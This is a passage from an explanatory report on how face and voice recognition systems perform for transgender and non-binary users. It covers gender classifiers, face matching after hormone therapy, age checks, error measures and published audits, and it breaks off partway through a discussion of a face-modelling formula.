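# Computer Vision and Speech Recognition for Transgender Users: Performance, Benefits and Harms

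## What the systems do and how their errors are counted

Computer vision extracts information from images, and speech technology extracts it from voice recordings. They are now used to unlock phones by face, check callers' voices on bank lines, estimate the ages of website visitors and caption video calls. Transgender people use all of these systems, sometimes with a face or voice that has changed since they supplied the reference photo or recording, and with identity documents that may be out of date. How well a system serves them depends on its task and on how the tester counts its errors.

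### Gender, sex and transition

A transgender (or trans) person's gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth, while a cisgender (or cis) person's gender matches it. Non-binary people have a gender that is not simply man or woman. The word transgender usually includes them, though some studies count them separately.

Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, distinguish sex (chromosomes, hormones, reproductive organs and so on) from gender, which they treat as a matter of self-identification, and both from gender expression, which is how a person behaves and presents to others. Expression is an unreliable guide to gender, since many women have short hair and wear no make-up. Misgendering means addressing or classifying a person as a gender they do not identify with, and both people and software can do it.

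Transition covers the social, legal and medical steps a person takes to live in their gender, such as changing their name, amending their passport or taking hormones. Some trans people take every step and some take none, so "after transition" does not describe one kind of face or voice. The standards of care of the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) include hormonal and surgical treatment, voice therapy and hair removal.

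Hormones affect the voice unevenly. Listeners hear the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (Hz), as pitch. *Different measures of fundamental frequency and vocal satisfaction* reports that in Brazil this rate averages 80 to 150 Hz in cis men and 150 to 250 Hz in cis women. Testosterone usually lowers it. In *Testosterone therapy masculinizes speech and gender presentation in transgender men*, Hodges-Simeon, Grail and colleagues (2021) recorded 26 trans men and four non-binary people, all on testosterone. Their average was 116.8 Hz, close to the 110.6 Hz of the cis men in the study and far from the 192.5 Hz of the cis women. Their vocal tract length, which shapes the resonance of a voice, was in between, at 15.7 cm, compared with 16.9 cm for cis men and 15.0 cm for cis women. So a trans man can have a typically male pitch with a less typical resonance. The study had no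 recordings from before treatment and could only compare groups, but earlier studies that followed individuals found drops of roughly 60 to 70 Hz. *Application of the transgender male voice questionnaire in a Brazilian population sample* cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which 21% of people had not reached the usual cis male pitch after at least a year on testosterone.

Feminizing hormones do not raise pitch, as Mayo Clinic tells patients. The review *Speech therapy for transgender women* explains that puberty changes the larynx irreversibly. Trans women who want a higher voice turn to training, surgery or both. The review puts the minimum pitch at which listeners hear a voice as female between 145 and 165 Hz. Speakers can get much of the way there just by changing how they speak. In *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, male speakers who feminized their voice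 while reading a sentence raised their pitch from 110.6 Hz to 162.2 Hz. Training can also help a person move between masculine, neutral and feminine voices, so one speaker may give a voice system quite different recordings on the same day.

Hormones redistribute facial fat and alter skin and facial hair. Surgery can reshape the brow, nose and jaw, and fillers change contours without surgery. In *3D Stereophotogrammetry Analysis and Psychosocial Outcomes of Injectable Fillers*, clinicians measured the distances between fixed landmarks on patients' faces, such as the hairline and the chin, before filler injections and again 30 days later. Many face classifiers also use landmarks. A haircut or make-up changes how a person looks in a photograph within hours, without medical treatment.

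### The tasks

NIST, the US standards institute that runs the main public tests of face software, divides the field into recognition, which concerns who is in an image, and analysis, which concerns facts about the image (Hanaoka 2025, *FATE*). Voice software splits along similar lines.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Typical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face detection | An image | The position of any faces | Camera makers; other face systems, as a first step |
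| Gender classification from a face | One face image | A gender label, usually "male" or "female" | Advertisers, security firms, dataset builders |
| One-to-one face matching | Two face images | Same person or not | Phone makers, border agencies, building security |
| One-to-many face matching | One face image and a stored gallery | A list of candidate identities, or none | Police, visa and licensing offices, casinos |
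| Age estimation | One face image | An age in years, or a yes or no at a limit | Alcohol sellers, age-restricted websites |
| Transcription | A recording of speech | Text | Captioning and dictation services, voice assistants |
| Gender classification from a voice | A recording of speech | A gender label | Call-analytics firms, speech researchers |
| Speaker verification | A new recording and a stored one | Same speaker or not | Call centers, makers of phones and smart speakers |

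A gender classifier works on one image at a time. The software finds and crops the face, evens out its size, angle and lighting, extracts features, and assigns a label from a list that the developers fixed in advance. That list usually has two entries, so a non-binary person cannot get a correct answer however good the software is. Quaresmini and Zanotti add that companies typically do not document whether the label stands for gender or for sex. It is also unclear which features drive the result. Hairstyle seems to matter a good deal, even in systems meant to read only the face. (The literature often calls this task automatic gender recognition, which adds to the confusion with face recognition.)

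Face matching compares faces instead of assigning them to categories. As Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a trained network turns each face into a vector (a list of numbers). The software compares two vectors to produce a similarity score, and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. One-to-many matching compares one face with every face in a gallery and returns the candidates who score above the threshold. In police investigations, the operator may set the threshold to zero. The search then always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, even when the person is not in the gallery, and a human reviewer has to choose among them or reject them all.

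People often confuse gender classification with face recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes the press coverage of an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which one gender classifier mislabeled 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Headlines presented this as a result about facial recognition, which the audit had not tested. Grother and colleagues also criticize this confusion. The distinction matters just as much for trans users. An audit of commercial face services found that they mislabeled the gender of many trans men, but this doesn't show whether a trans man's phone will recognize him. Even if it always does, an advertising screen may still mislabel his gender.

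Age estimation, like gender classification, needs only one image, which the software can then delete. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, describe the usual arrangement for age-restricted goods, which is a challenge age set above the legal limit. With a challenge age of 25, anyone whose estimate is 25 or more passes, and everyone else must prove their age another way, often with an identity document. This may be awkward for a trans adult whose document shows an old name or photograph.

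Transcription software converts speech to text, and speaker verification software checks who is speaking. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Toussaint Hutiri and Ding, 2022) describes how verification works. A customer enrolls with one recording, and the software scores how similar it is to a recording from a later call, then compares the score with a threshold, much as in face matching. Mexico uses speaker recognition to let pensioners prove by telephone that they are alive, so a failed match there can keep a person from receiving their income. Transcription doesn't rely on a stored recording that can go out of date, but speech datasets contain few trans voices for developers to use in training or testing.

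### Which answer counts as correct

To count errors, a tester needs a reference label, the answer treated as correct. For age estimation, the label is a date of birth. For matching, it is whether the two samples come from the same person. For gender, it could be self-declared gender, legal sex, sex recorded at birth, or gender as strangers perceive it.

Quaresmini and Zanotti argue for using self-declared gender, because gender is a matter of self-identification and no camera can observe it. Similarly, *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) says researchers should use gender identity only where participants can report it themselves. The practical objection is that most image collections come from the web, with no way to reach the people in them and ask. Quaresmini and Zanotti raise a more pointed objection to their own proposal, which is that an operator who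 can ask people their gender seems to have no reason to run a classifier.

Builders of large image datasets mostly use perceived gender. In *VisoGender* (2023), outside annotators judged from facial features, hair and clothing whether a person's presentation was masculine or feminine, and the paper warns that their labels may differ from the person's own identity. The argument for this label is that an image shows only appearance, which may be what a researcher needs to study how strangers or machines treat people. However, annotators' judgments reflect the conventions of their time. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which uses software to assign such labels at scale, acknowledges that the process can make passing social norms look like objective truth.

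Perceived and self-reported gender labels can differ widely. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) assigned genders to 5,670 computer science faculty, using software that guessed from names and human coders who judged by perception, and checked the results against a survey in which some faculty had stated their own gender. Among those who had, the method mislabeled no women, two men and all 15 non-binary scholars. The coders had marked three of the 15 as non-binary, but the name software had already labeled those three as men or women. A test that relied on perceived gender would have missed most of this group.

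Agencies and companies that already hold legal sex in their records can use it at no extra cost. But a person's legal sex depends on their country's law and on whether they have applied to change the entry. Two trans women with identical histories can have different legal sexes because they live in different countries.

Some people favor sex recorded at birth as the label because they think certain uses, such as single-sex services or some medical risk estimates, should follow the body a person was born with. There is also a technical argument for it. Classifiers rely on features that at best correlate with sex, as Quaresmini and Zanotti themselves stress, so one might judge the software by whether it gets sex right. But hormones, surgery and presentation alter some of these features, so judging the software by this label may test it on something the face no longer shows. In medicine, a risk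 may also depend on current hormones or on which organs a person has, and sex recorded at birth does not establish either.

Whether a classifier's label counts as an error depends on what it is compared with. If a classifier labels a trans woman "male", the label is wrong compared with her self-declared gender but correct compared with the sex recorded at her birth. If the comparison is with legal sex, the result depends on her documents, and if it is with perceived gender, the result depends on who judged her photograph.

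The same split appeared outside a test in the Australian case of Roxanne Tickle, which Quaresmini and Zanotti recount from press reports. Gender-classification software on Giggle, a women-only platform, accepted Tickle, a trans woman, and months later a human reviewer classified her as a man and blocked her account. The reviewer's decision was the error if the standard is self-declared gender, and the software's was if the standard is sex recorded at birth.

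In every other task the gender label only sorts people into groups for comparison, but it still limits which error rates can be calculated. Grother and colleagues ran 189 matching algorithms on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people, and the accompanying records gave sex and age. A sex field cannot separate trans women from cis women, or trans men from cis men, so even a test of that size yields no error rate for trans people.

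### The measures

The basic measure for classifiers is the true positive rate, the share of a group's members whom the software labels correctly. Suppose the software labels seven of ten trans women "female" and three "male". Scored against self-declared gender, the true positive rate is 70%. Scored against sex recorded at birth, it is 30%. If four of the women have changed their legal sex and the software labeled all four "female", the rate scored against legal sex is also 70%, but the errors are now the labels given to the three women labeled "female" whose documents still read "male".

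Testers need to compute the true positive rate for each group separately. In a test of 1,000 faces, 980 cis and 20 trans, a classifier that gets 960 cis faces and 10 trans faces right has an overall accuracy of 97% but a true positive rate of only 50% for trans people.

Matching and verification can fail in two ways, so they need two measures. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine users whom the check turns away, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostors whom it lets through. (Grother and colleagues use the terms false non-match rate and false match rate for single comparisons.) Both rates depend on the threshold. Suppose a bank's voice check scores callers from 0 to 100. Ten genuine callers score 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 81, 77, 72, 64 and 55, and ten impostors score 70, 61, 58, 49, 44, 40, 33, 28, 20 and 12.

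With the threshold at 60, one genuine caller fails, for a false rejection rate of 10%, and two impostors get in, for a false acceptance rate of 20%. At 75 no impostor gets in, but three genuine callers fail. At 62 both rates are 10%, so the equal error rate is 10%. Researchers like this measure because it summarizes a system's accuracy in one number.

Hardly anyone runs a system at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. Suppose ten more genuine callers enrolled before they began testosterone, and each now scores 15 points lower than their counterpart in the first group (the size of the drop is invented). Their equal error rate is 30%, at a threshold of 58. If the bank has set its threshold at 75 to keep impostors out, seven of these ten are rejected, compared with three of the first ten. Grother and colleagues point out that the vast majority of biometric systems apply one fixed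 threshold to everyone, and they criticize academic studies for ignoring this. An equal error rate calculated separately for each group uses a different threshold for each, so it doesn't measure the errors that most systems in use would make.

Speaker verification contests often rank entries by a weighted cost instead. Under one NIST formula that Toussaint Hutiri and Ding reproduce, the cost is 0.05 times the false rejection rate plus 0.95 times the false acceptance rate. Because the false acceptance rate counts nineteen times as much, a system can rank well while rejecting a fair number of genuine users.

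The more harmful error depends on the task. In one-to-one matching, a false rejection inconveniences the user, and Grother and colleagues note that a second attempt usually solves it. A second attempt is less likely to help if the stored photo or recording predates the user's transition, because the system compares it with the same old reference. In one-to-many searches, the greater danger to the individual is a false match, which in a visa or surveillance system can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

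Age estimation is usually scored by mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true age. If the software estimates a 30-year-old's age as 34 and a 20-year-old's as 18, the errors are four and two years, and the mean is three. Hanaoka and colleagues caution that this figure does not suit age checks, because it does not count how many estimates are far too high. A check with a challenge age of 25 should be judged by how often a 17-year-old passes and how often an adult has to produce other proof.

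The word error rate for transcription is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose a patient says the eight words "please call my doctor about the new prescription", and the software writes "please call the doctor about new prescription today". One word is wrong ("the" for "my"), one is missing ("the" before "new") and one is extra ("today"), so the rate is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. Every word counts equally, so changing one "she" to "he" in a hundred-word medical note raises the rate by one percentage point, the same as mishearing "the".

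## Testing systems that classify gender from faces

Researchers have tested gender classifiers since the 1990s, nearly always on photographs already sorted into men and women. Only a handful of tests have scored results for trans people separately. Their results depend on whose photographs they used and which labels developers built the software to return.

### From photograph to label

Vendors seldom publish how their classifiers work, so an academic system is easier to follow. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, built five classifiers with the same design. A free program called Dlib found the face in each photograph and cropped the image around it. Many systems then normalize the image, which, according to Quaresmini and Zanotti, also removes the neck and background. This should keep clothes and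 jewelry from affecting the result.

The next step is feature extraction. Many systems measure the positions of facial landmarks, and others analyze skin texture or the brightness of each pixel. Krishnan and colleagues used the patterns learned by neural networks already trained to recognize objects or faces in very large image collections, rather than choosing features by hand. They replaced the last layer of each network with new layers ending in two outputs, "male" and "female", and trained the result on tens of thousands of photographs labeled as one or the other.

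The two outputs start as raw scores, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns them into shares that add up to one:

share for "female" = e^f / (e^f + e^m)

Here f and m are the raw scores for "female" and "male", and e is about 2.718. Raw scores of 2 and 1 give 73% "female" and 27% "male". Raw scores of −5 and −6 give the same percentages, because only the difference between the two scores matters. The 73% therefore means only that "female" fits better than "male", even if the face doesn't closely resemble the women in the training photographs. The software has no way to report that neither label fits.

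In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker examined ten commercial services that analyze images for other companies' software, reading the documentation and submitting stock photographs. Eight of the ten returned a gender, always as one of two values. Seven used "male" and "female" or their initials. The eighth, from the US startup Clarifai, called its field "gender appearance" and used "masculine" and "feminine", which at least describe how a person looks.

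Services that supplied a confidence score never gave the chosen label less than 0.5, as expected if the scores for two labels must add up to one. Clarifai scored a photograph of a young woman beside a statue at 0.500002 for one label and 0.49997 for the other. Software that reads only the label would record her gender without showing that the two scores were almost equal. Microsoft, the Chinese company Face++ and the German company Baseapp gave no scores, so their customers could not have spotted such a case.

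### What the research took for granted

Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that, by the definitions in an international standard, "sex" would be a better word than "gender" for what they classify. They kept "gender" because earlier studies had used it. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined those studies to find out how the researchers understood gender.

Keyes searched the archives of seven highly cited journals and conferences in pattern recognition, the field that develops this software, and found 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017. I calculate from the percentages that 28 of them set out to classify gender and the other 30 used it as a test case for a more general method. Keyes checked each paper for three assumptions: that gender has only two categories, that a person's gender cannot change, and that physical features determine it.

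Fifty-five papers (94.8%) treated gender as binary, 42 (72.4%) as unchangeable and 35 (60.3%) as physical. Among the papers that set out to classify gender, 82.1% treated it as physical. Many of the remaining papers offered no broader view of gender, because they either barely discussed it or relied on grooming instead of anatomy, for instance by treating lipstick as a sign that a person is not male.

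The figure for two categories is the most reliable, since it only requires checking whether a paper's dataset has two labels. Keyes had to rely on passing remarks to infer that researchers believed gender cannot change. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected an image tagged "female" showed "a man in a wig". Another paper listed gender with age and race as a biological trait. Keyes was the only coder, and another reader might have coded some of these remarks differently.

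Keyes also found 12 papers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, that used such software as a research tool, mostly to study social media. None mentioned trans people or any limits in how the software classifies gender. One paper defended its results by citing the software's average confidence, about 95%. Another checked the labels against Twitter biographies. Of 2,433 users who described themselves with words like "wife" or "mom", the software labeled 82% female, and of 2,033 who used words like "husband" or "dad", it labeled 86% male. The two papers studied different people, but a confidence score can't replace a comparison with what people say about themselves.

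### The 2019 audit of commercial services

Scheuerman and colleagues made that comparison for trans people, and their audit is still the usual baseline. They chose five of the ten services for a larger test: Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They excluded some of the others on ethical grounds, including Face++, which reserved the right to use customers' photographs in its own research. Google's service returned no gender field, so they scored only the other four.

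The researchers collected photographs with self-declared gender labels from Instagram. Seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances suggested gender terms, and the researchers chose seven that were common as hashtags and fairly clear in meaning: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They left out #transgender because it could mean several things. They used Instagram's feed of recent posts because celebrities dominate its feed of popular ones, and kept 350 photographs for each hashtag, 2,450 in all. They counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman. The table gives each service's true positive rate for each group.

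| Service | #transman | #transwoman | #man | #woman | #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 61.7% | 90.6% | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 76.0% | 77.4% | 98.3% | 95.1% | 0% |
| IBM | 71.4% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 72.8% | 87.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 0% |
| Average | 70.5% | 87.3% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 0% |

Scheuerman and colleagues entered 0% for these groups without scoring photographs, because none of the services had a correct label for them. The services still labeled these people, and sometimes disagreed. For one agender person, who wore a T-shirt with the words "not cis", Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft chose male and Amazon chose female.

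Results varied widely between services. Clarifai did best on trans men and worst on trans women, while Amazon did worst on trans men and second best on trans women. (The paper's text names Microsoft as the best service for trans men, but Clarifai did best by the paper's counts.) With 350 photographs, chance could move each service's rate for trans men by about five percentage points either way. That is too little to explain the 14-point gap between Amazon and Clarifai, but it could explain the gap between IBM and Microsoft.

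A buyer who compared only the columns for men and women would have chosen Microsoft's system, which was almost perfect on both but labeled more than a quarter of the trans men female.

It is unclear why trans men fared worse. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the services were trained on few trans faces and on a narrower range of male faces than female ones, but they had no access to any vendor's training data. Some people who posted under #transman may also have only just started testosterone, or never wanted it, but the study collected no information on hormones or surgery. Microsoft labeled one trans man female even though he had a beard and was holding a syringe, apparently of testosterone.

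### How far to trust the baseline

The hashtags are an imperfect record of identity. Scheuerman and colleagues point out that many trans men call themselves men, so the #man photographs may include some of them, and the #woman photographs may likewise include some trans women. If so, the true gap between cis and trans people is probably wider than the table shows. Many posts also carried more than one of the hashtags. Trans women who tag their photographs #transwoman may differ from those who prefer not to announce that they are trans. Because the researchers did not store usernames, several photographs could show the same person.

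The photographs were also easier to classify than those a shop camera would take. The researchers required a single face, at least three-quarters of it visible, and dropped pixelated or heavily filtered images. People also choose which pictures of themselves to post. A trans woman may get a different label when she has done her hair and make-up than when she is on her way home from the gym.

For women, the paper lists 100 correct labels and no errors from Microsoft, although the counts for every other result add up to 350. The paper doesn't explain the gap. It may be a mistake in the table, or the service may have returned results for only some of the images. The gap makes little difference to the four-service average, which would drop from 98.3% to about 97.4% if Microsoft had mislabeled the other 250 women as often as Clarifai, the least accurate service for women.

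CU Boulder's press release on the study, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem*, reports that the systems get a transgender person wrong "more than one third of the time". Only one result in the table fits, Amazon's error rate of 38.3% on trans men. Averaged across the four services, the error rate was 29.5% for trans men and 12.7% for trans women, or 21% for the two groups together. Counting non-binary people as trans, as many identify, raises the rate to 68%, because the services mislabelled all of them. The press release also describes the #man and #woman groups as cisgender, though the study explicitly makes no such assumption.

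The College Fix, a conservative news site about US universities, objected to the study's premise. Its article argued that no one can tell a person's inner identity from a photograph, and that it is hard to see how a company could build such software without relying on the shared characteristics of each sex. The first point is sound, and Scheuerman and colleagues make it themselves. But the results don't support the claim that the software detects sex, because the services labeled 87.3% of the trans women female and 70.5% of the trans men male. They were responding to appearance, which in these photographs matched self-declared gender more often than it matched sex recorded at birth.

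Some vendors have since withdrawn their gender fields, but a service can still assign gender through image labeling, which a test of the gender field alone would miss. The services in the audit also offered labeling, which lists what the software detects in an image, using thousands of possible labels. Scheuerman and colleagues read the labels for 100 posts from each hashtag. Google, which had no gender field, labeled a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick "lady". Microsoft labeled a trans woman with bright lipstick "boy". Since the labels don't exclude each other, an image could also receive both "man" and "woman", as happened to a muscular trans man whose gender Microsoft's classifier had got right.

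### Tests on surgical patients

Plastic surgeons have produced most of the newer results on trans people as a by-product of studying facial feminization surgery, which aims to give a trans woman a more typically female face. They want to know whether strangers will see her as a woman afterwards, and several teams have used gender classifiers in place of strangers, including Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020) in *Facial Recognition Neural Networks Confirm Success of Facial Feminization Surgery*.

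Alper, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Age and Gender Perception Using Facial Recognition Software Following Facial Feminization Surgery*, ran Amazon's software on standardized frontal photographs of 27 trans women. It labeled 48.1% of them female before surgery and 74.1% afterwards. Both figures are well below the 90.6% that the software scored on the #transwoman photographs. Amazon may have changed the software in between, but differences between the photographs are a likelier reason. Clinics pose every patient the same way, and people who seek this operation often do so because others read their faces as male. The Instagram photographs probably overrepresent women whose faces others read as female. Neither group represents trans women in general, so neither result gives an accuracy rate for trans women as a whole.

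The clinical sample is also small. Twenty of 27 patients received the label "female" after surgery, which is compatible with a true rate of about 55% to 87%.

In the conference abstract *Facial Feminization Surgery*, Choe, Bregman and colleagues (2023) compared the results of different operations on 303 patients, using four neural networks and a panel of 917 members of the public. The networks correctly classified 98% of cis men and 99% of cis women, but misgendered 52% of the patients before surgery. After a combination of all the procedures, the networks were right 98% of the time and the public 97%. The networks and the public largely agreed, which suggests that such networks track how strangers perceive a face. This is not evidence that they track gender, since both misgendered about half the patients before surgery, and surgery did not change anyone's gender.

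Choe and colleagues report that better gendering by the software was associated with greater patient satisfaction. Alper and colleagues found no significant relationship, but their sample of 27 patients is too small to rule one out.

Surgery also allows a cleaner test of which features determine the label, because it changes only part of the face. *Facial Determinants of Artificial Intelligence-Perceived Gender and Age Following Facial Feminization Surgery* describes composite photographs of 31 trans women in which only the upper, middle or lower third of the face showed the result of surgery. Amazon's femininity score rose most for the lower and upper thirds. The lower face accounted for the increase in younger patients, and the upper face in older patients. In the study by Choe and colleagues, changing the area where the nose meets the forehead had nearly as much effect as all the operations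 together.

These results suggest that bone structure matters, but they don't rule out an effect of hair. Earlier research that Scheuerman and colleagues cite found that eyes, cheeks and lips predicted the label and hair length did not, while Quaresmini and Zanotti cite work in which hairstyle was crucial. CU Boulder reports that when Scheuerman, a man with long hair, submitted his own photograph, half the services labeled him female. The effect of hair probably differs between systems, so a tester should try each system on the same person with different hair and make-up before relying on it.

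All the patients in these studies were trans women. Nothing comparable exists for trans men, whom the commercial services mislabeled more often.

### Would better training data help?

If classifiers fail on trans and non-binary people because the training data lacks their faces, adding those faces should help. Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) tried this for non-binary people in *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*. They built one collection of about 12,000 images of 168 people, balanced by race and including 21 LGBTQ people, and another of about 2,000 images of 67 public figures whom Wikipedia listed as non-binary.

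Wu and colleagues started with a two-label classifier trained on a standard set of photographs from Flickr. It scored 94.37% on test images from the same set but 51.67% on 1,260 images from the new collections. On the new images, its accuracy was 87.87% for men, 85.75% for women and 0% for non-binary people, for whom it had no label. Wu and colleagues then added a third label and adapted the network to the new images in two different ways. They combined the two resulting versions with VGG16, a separate ready-made network that they had adapted to the same images. Overall accuracy rose to 90.39%, and accuracy for non-binary people rose to 91.97%.

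Nearly all of that gain comes from the third label. The final system got 488 more images right than the original, and 469 of them were images of non-binary people, whom the original could not label correctly. Men and women account for the other 19.

The 91.97% figure probably would not hold for people who were not in the training images. Wu and colleagues describe dividing their data by image, with 1,019 non-binary images for training, 509 for tuning and 510 for the final test. With only 67 people and about 30 images of each, the same person could easily appear in both the training and test images, and the network might then get the label right by recognizing the face. Krishnan and colleagues avoided this by keeping the people in their training and validation images separate. A network could also learn to associate the non-binary label with stage make-up and professional photography, because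 the people pictured are celebrities and the three shown as examples of the non-binary collection are all drag performers.

Even a system that worked on strangers could be wrong most of the time when it labeled someone non-binary, because so few people are. Suppose that 10 people in a crowd of 1,000 are non-binary, and that the software labels nine of them correctly but mistakes 5% of the other 990 for non-binary. (The 5% is invented, as Wu and colleagues give no such figure.) It would label about 59 people non-binary, and about 50 of them would be men and women.

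The study gives no separate results for trans men or trans women. It reports that people of color, LGBTQ people, and people with glasses or heavy make-up were more likely than others to be among those still misclassified.

Racially balanced training data has not closed other accuracy gaps. Krishnan and colleagues trained their five classifiers on a collection with similar numbers of Black, White, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Latino faces, and most reached about 91% accuracy overall. All five still did worst on Black women, with an average accuracy of 74.9%. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that differences in facial structure partly explain this. No published test appears to have scored Black trans women or Black trans men separately, and Scheuerman and colleagues did not record skin tone, so it's unknown whether classifiers make even more errors on people who are both Black and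 trans.

Scheuerman and colleagues argue that no amount of training data would solve the problem, because the developers chose two gender categories before collecting any. The researchers would prefer that the software drop gender and report visible features such as a beard or make-up. Quaresmini and Zanotti would keep the classifier but let people correct it.

### Vision-language models

Since 2023, general-purpose vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have let anyone get a guess at a person's gender from a photograph without buying a classifier. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a study in which GPT-4 correctly labeled the gender of all 5,400 faces in a balanced test set, compared with 99% for DeepFace, a specialized program. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT can recognize 'facial identities,' perform age estimation* (2024) covers the same research.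 A perfect score on a set sorted into men and women doesn't show how well a model classifies trans people. The commercial services in the 2019 audit were also close to perfect on the #man and #woman photographs.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers continued to study how vision-language models handle gender, but no published test of these models appears to score trans people separately. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, tested whether a model associates men and women with different kinds of work. They sorted 220 photographs of faces by perceived binary gender, so any trans people in the set would not have been identified as trans.

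*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tests four openly available models on images that give no clue to gender. The researchers generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, and a person checked each one and removed any with visible signs of gender. They asked what the figure was doing, to see whether the models would mention gender unprompted, and separately told the models to guess whether the figure was male or female.

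A vision-language model can reply that it can't tell a person's gender, or that a photograph doesn't show it. But a customer who needs a value for a database will usually ask the model to choose one of two words, which recreates the two-value field that vendors once built into their software. Whoever writes the question now decides whether to impose that limit.

A test can offer a third gender category and still exclude it from the results. *Beyond Content* (2025) used three vision-language models to count men and women in AI-generated images, asking each model to choose between "male", "female" and "neither". It counted an image as male or female only if at least two models agreed on that label, and as "neither" otherwise. It then calculated the share of men after leaving out every "neither" image. That may be reasonable for AI-generated images, but with photographs of real people it would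 exclude most of those who don't fit the two categories, along with everyone on whom no two models agreed.

Researchers cannot rerun the 2019 test on a current model. Scheuerman and colleagues deleted the photographs after the study and did not publish the dataset, because a collection of labeled trans faces could harm the people in it. A new test would need trans volunteers who agree to the use of their photographs, and a way to keep those photographs from anyone who wanted to train software to identify trans people.

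## Testing face matching and age estimation after transition

The main risk for a trans person in face matching is that the stored photograph may show their face before transition. Researchers have tested matching across hormone therapy on only a few dozen people, with software that predates current systems. No published test of an age check appears to report results for trans people.

### How a genuine pair fails to match

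Face matching starts with aligning the images. In *LBP-based periocular recognition on challenging face datasets*, Mahalingam and Ricanek (2013) rotated, scaled and cropped each image using the centers of the eyes as anchor points. In a current system, a neural network then converts the aligned image into a vector, usually of several hundred numbers, and no single number represents a feature such as jaw width. Developers train the network on millions of photographs until it produces similar vectors for pictures of the same person and dissimilar vectors for pictures of different people.

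A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For vectors a and b with three numbers each:

similarity = (a1 × b1 + a2 × b2 + a3 × b3) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose a bank stores the vector (2, 2, 1) when a trans woman opens her account, and sets its threshold at 0.70. Her selfie a month later gives (2, 1, 2). Both vectors have length 3, so the score is (4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or 0.89, and the bank accepts the selfie. Two years later, after hormones and surgery, her selfie gives (3, 0, 0). The score is 6 / 9, or 0.67, and the bank rejects the selfie.

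Suppose a trans woman's match score fell by 0.08 because of softer skin and fuller cheeks, by 0.06 because her hair now covers her temples, and by 0.08 because of brow surgery. Any two of these changes would have left her score at 0.73 or higher, but all three together put it under the threshold. (These numbers are invented, and in a real network the losses would not simply add up.) Her bank could accept her by lowering the threshold, but it would then accept more impostors too.

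ISSM's *Hormonal Therapy Changes Facial Features in Transgender Patients, Study Finds* describes Dutch research in which hormones changed patients' faces within the first year, and the changes may continue for at least a year. Hair affects face matching as well as gender classification. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that the usual accuracy gap between men and women largely disappeared once they balanced the test images for how much of the face hair covered. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) attributes the gap mainly to hairstyles, make-up and the size and shape of the face. Neither face recognition study looked at trans people, but many people change all of these features when they transition.

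### Faces before and after hormones

Gayathri Mahalingam and Karl Ricanek of the University of North Carolina Wilmington ran the first tests, reported in *Is the eye region more reliable than the face?* (2013). They collected images of people on hormone therapy and compared a commercial matcher with three methods that describe an image's texture. One of these, local binary patterns, compares each pixel with its neighbors, records which are brighter, and tallies the patterns. The texture methods performed better on the area around the eyes alone than on the whole face. According to *Robust Transgender Face Recognition* (Kumar, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016), the study covered 11 people, and the eye area's advantage averaged just over 4%.

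The larger study, *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation* (Mahalingam, Ricanek and Albert, 2014), came a year later and used more than 1.2 million images of 38 people, taken over periods of several months to three years of hormone therapy. It measured rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the right person is the top candidate. A texture method that combined the areas around both eyes beat two commercial full-face systems, PittPatt by 76.83% and FaceVACS by 56.23%. If those are percentage points, PittPatt's accuracy was at most 23% and FaceVACS's at most 44%. If they are relative gains, both systems may have done better. *A Survey on Periocular Biometrics Research* (2018) reports that face matchers began to fail after only a few months of treatment.

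Eye-area methods do not usually beat full-face matchers. Mahalingam and Ricanek's other 2013 paper, which aligned faces by the eyes, compared an eye-area method with a commercial full-face matcher on four ordinary collections of photographs. The full-face matcher did better on all four, by 99.7% to 92.4% on one collection and by a hundredth of a point on a set of identical twins. So the eye area probably did better on the hormone images because hormones change the cheeks, jaw and skin more than the area around the eyes. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the hormone images came from home videos with poor lighting and awkward angles, and the same full-face matcher can do badly without hormones. It scored only 51.6% on scanned police photographs from the 1960s to the 1990s, some of them taken decades apart.

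Kumar and colleagues tried to model the change directly. They treated a face as a sum of four parts:

x = µ + Aα + Bβ + η

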